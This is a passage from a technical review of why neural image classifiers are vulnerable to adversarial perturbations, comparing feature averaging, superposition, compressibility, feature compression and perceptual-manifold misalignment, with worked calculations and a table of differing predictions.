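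Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and the averaging theorem confirms that it is not necessary. The clustered data have no more orthogonal clusters than dimensions, and the network has enough neurons to give each cluster its own. Training still gives all the clusters of a class one shared direction. Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that individual features remain recoverable, so this sharing is not superposition.

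A related explanation is that networks are more vulnerable when their weights compress well, for example because a few directions dominate each layer. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2026) reports that compressibility has this effect even after adversarial training, and that it contributes to universal perturbations.

### Feature compression

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposes that classifiers are fragile because they base their decisions on a compressed version of the input. Gao and colleagues develop this idea mathematically, mainly for linear networks. They compare the smallest change to an input that fools the network with the smallest change that fools a rule that picks the nearest data point.

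In one of their examples, the data are the 2^d points x = Az. Each entry of z is +1 or −1, A is a d × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label is the last entry of z. Points with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart. The label multiplies the last column of A, whose length is about √d. But if a linear network's output equals the label, that output cannot depend on the other columns, so the network uses only the part of the last column that is orthogonal to all of them. The length of this part is the absolute value of a Gaussian number, typically about 0.7 in any dimension. The network is therefore only about 1/√d times as robust as the nearest-point rule.

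Gao and colleagues tested this with linear networks of 3,000 hidden neurons, trained with Adam on data with d = 12. Of 50 runs, 20 classified the whole training set correctly, and 18 of those learned nearly the predicted direction. In these 18, the perturbation needed to fool the network averaged 0.36 times the length of the last column, compared with a predicted 0.33. They also report that the theory matches experiments with ImageNet networks.

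The theorem's assumption about the outputs leaves only one possible linear function, so the fragility comes from what a linear network can represent. The theorem therefore does not explain why training selects a fragile network when a robust one is available. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues argue that the required perturbation shrinks by roughly the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction to the nearest point of another class. The 1/√d rate follows if these directions are like independent random vectors, but Gao and colleagues assume this rather than derive it from training.

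Feature averaging is an example of such compression. The cosine between z = Σ_k y_k μ_k and the difference between two centers with opposite labels is √(2/K), or 0.45 for ten clusters. This equals the ratio of the averaging network's radius, 0.316, to the attainable radius, 0.707. The averaging theorem also explains why training leads to the direction z, which the compression account does not.

### Exponential misalignment

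Salvatore and colleagues study all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability is high enough, then estimate its dimension by counting the directions that carry most of the variance. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, the samples had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of a class had only about 10. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the samples had more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

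According to Salvatore and colleagues, the perceptual manifold of every class fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it. They call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the manifolds had fewer dimensions as robust accuracy rose, but still had about 250 in the most robust networks. Some samples from the manifolds looked like the class's animal or object, but only in the most robust networks and for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

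The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because fragility by itself can produce a high measured dimension. The samples start as noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions. In a fragile network, a short step reaches a probability of 0.9, so each sample stays close to its starting noise. A more robust network requires a longer path, along which the samples can become more alike. Strictly, the set has full dimension for every network with continuous outputs, since a small enough change to one of its points keeps the probability above 0.9.

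Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a model in which the manifold is a randomly positioned d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, so it falls as d grows. For D = 3,072, it drops from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is several times the size of the usual perturbations on CIFAR-10, so high dimension alone does not produce realistic adversarial examples even in this model.

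The clustered model also shows that the amount of space a class occupies does not determine robustness. When each class has the same number of clusters, both the nearest-center rule and the linear classifier along z assign half of the input space to each class. Yet with ten clusters, the robust radius is 0.71 for the nearest-center rule and 0.32 for the linear classifier. Misalignment therefore describes a difference between networks and people but does not identify how training creates it. Feature averaging could be one cause.

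### Predictions that differ

The table compares how the robust radius, relative to the length of the inputs, should change under several of these accounts. The row on leftover weights refers to the random components that remain after training when the initial weights are not small.

| Cause | More subclasses per label | More input dimensions, same clusters | Narrower hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
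| Feature averaging | shrinks like 1/√K | no change | no change if both class directions fit |
| Leftover initial weights | no change | shrinks like 1/√d | no clear prediction |
| Superposition | shrinks if the layer must represent more features than it has dimensions | no change | shrinks |
| Feature compression | no clear prediction | can shrink like 1/√d relative to the best classifier | no clear prediction |

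**Subclasses.** Min and Vidal found that ReLU networks became more fragile when the number of synthetic clusters rose from 10 to 20. None of the image experiments described here varies the number of subclasses while keeping the number of labels fixed. One could do so by merging either 4 or all 100 CIFAR-100 classes into two labels. If the subclasses were orthogonal, averaging over 100 instead of 4 would reduce the radius by a factor of five.

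**Input dimension.** Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by repeating pixels, which adds dimensions without adding subclasses. Ordinarily trained networks became much more fragile relative to the length of the image vector. The explanation based on leftover initial weights predicts this change, because the enlarged images leave most directions of the input space unused. The explanation based on averaging does not predict it.

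The prediction from superposition about layer width holds in the small linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues but not in their vision transformers, where changing the width barely affected robust accuracy.

The accounts also disagree about what adversarial training does. Shamir and colleagues say it mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the overall boundary similar, whereas Li and Li prove that it changes which features the network learns. In synthetic experiments by Li and colleagues, who proved the averaging theorem, adversarial training turned neurons from the class averages toward separate cluster centers, which supports a change in features.

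### From two-layer networks to real ones

The fragility theorems assume nearly orthogonal clusters, Euclidean perturbations, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent or gradient flow. Simple calculations indicate which of these assumptions matter most.

#### Correlated subclasses

As in the limit network of Min and colleagues, averaging does less harm when the subclasses of a class resemble one another. Suppose each class has K1 centers, any two centers of the same class have inner product r, and centers of different classes are orthogonal. The linear classifier that adds the centers of one class and subtracts those of the other has the radius

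√((1 + (K1 − 1)r)/(2K1)).

With 50 clusters per class, this is 0.10 when r = 0 and 0.36 when r = 0.25. The corresponding values for the nearest-center rule are 0.71 and 0.61 if it only has to separate each pair of centers from opposite classes.

Similarity between classes makes the problem harder for every classifier. If each center instead has an inner product of 0.5 with one center of the other class and 0 with all the rest, the nearest-center classifier's radius falls from 0.71 to 0.5. With ten clusters, the linear classifier's radius falls by the same proportion, from 0.32 to 0.22.

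#### Other norms

Under other norms, the effect of averaging depends on how the cluster centers lie relative to the coordinate axes. If each of ten centers lies along its own axis, the radii at the centers are as follows.

| Limit on the perturbation | Averaging network | Nearest-center rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any coordinate (ℓ∞) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 0.32 | 0.71 |
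| Sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) | 1 | 1 |

Averaging is most harmful under the ℓ∞ limit, which lets an attacker change every coordinate by the full allowed amount. Under the ℓ1 limit, the attacker gains nothing by spreading the change over many coordinates. If the centers are instead random vectors spread over many coordinates, averaging reduces the radius by about the same factor, √(2/K), in all three norms. Images are more like this second case, because an object usually covers many pixels.

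#### Adam

Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so unlike gradient descent, it can behave differently if all the data are rotated. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. If the class average is spread over many coordinates like a Gaussian vector, this step has a cosine of about 0.8 with the direction gradient descent would take, so Adam doesn't remove averaging at the start. *The Rich and the Simple* finds that Adam learns more varied features than gradient descent, which suggests that later steps may still separate the clusters.

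#### Convolution and depth

Li and Li show that a feature-learning proof can include convolution, but their data contain no subclasses, and their network has only one hidden layer. They leave deep networks and multi-step attacks to future work. Their model also suggests that convolution adds another form of summation. Even if every neuron detects only one feature, summing its responses over all patches lets many weak signals outweigh a strong one.

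The evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments. A 4-layer ReLU network was fragile on Min and Vidal's clusters, and ResNet18 networks trained on ten labels were more robust than those trained on two. Both results are consistent with feature averaging, but neither measures how much of a deep network's fragility feature averaging causes.

#### The size of the effect

A rough estimate suggests that averaging is not the only cause of fragility in image classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues found that the perturbations needed to fool a CIFAR-10 network on a quarter of the images were about ten times as large for an adversarially trained network as for a standard one. The best possible classifier is at least as robust as the adversarially trained network, so the standard network is less robust than the best classifier by a factor of about ten or more. In the clustered model with K orthogonal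 subclasses, averaging makes a network √(K/2) times less robust than the best classifier, so a factor of ten requires 200 subclasses. But 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves little room for 200 orthogonal subclasses of similar size.

If the best classifier were as robust as Fawzi and colleagues' upper bound allows, the factor would be 500. For averaging alone to explain it, there would have to be 500,000 subclasses, ten times the number of training images. These numbers are only a guide, because real networks have more layers and more labels than this model. Still, other causes seem to account for much of the fragility of deep image classifiers, such as leftover initial weights, slowly learned features or an effect of depth that the two-layer theory does not describe.
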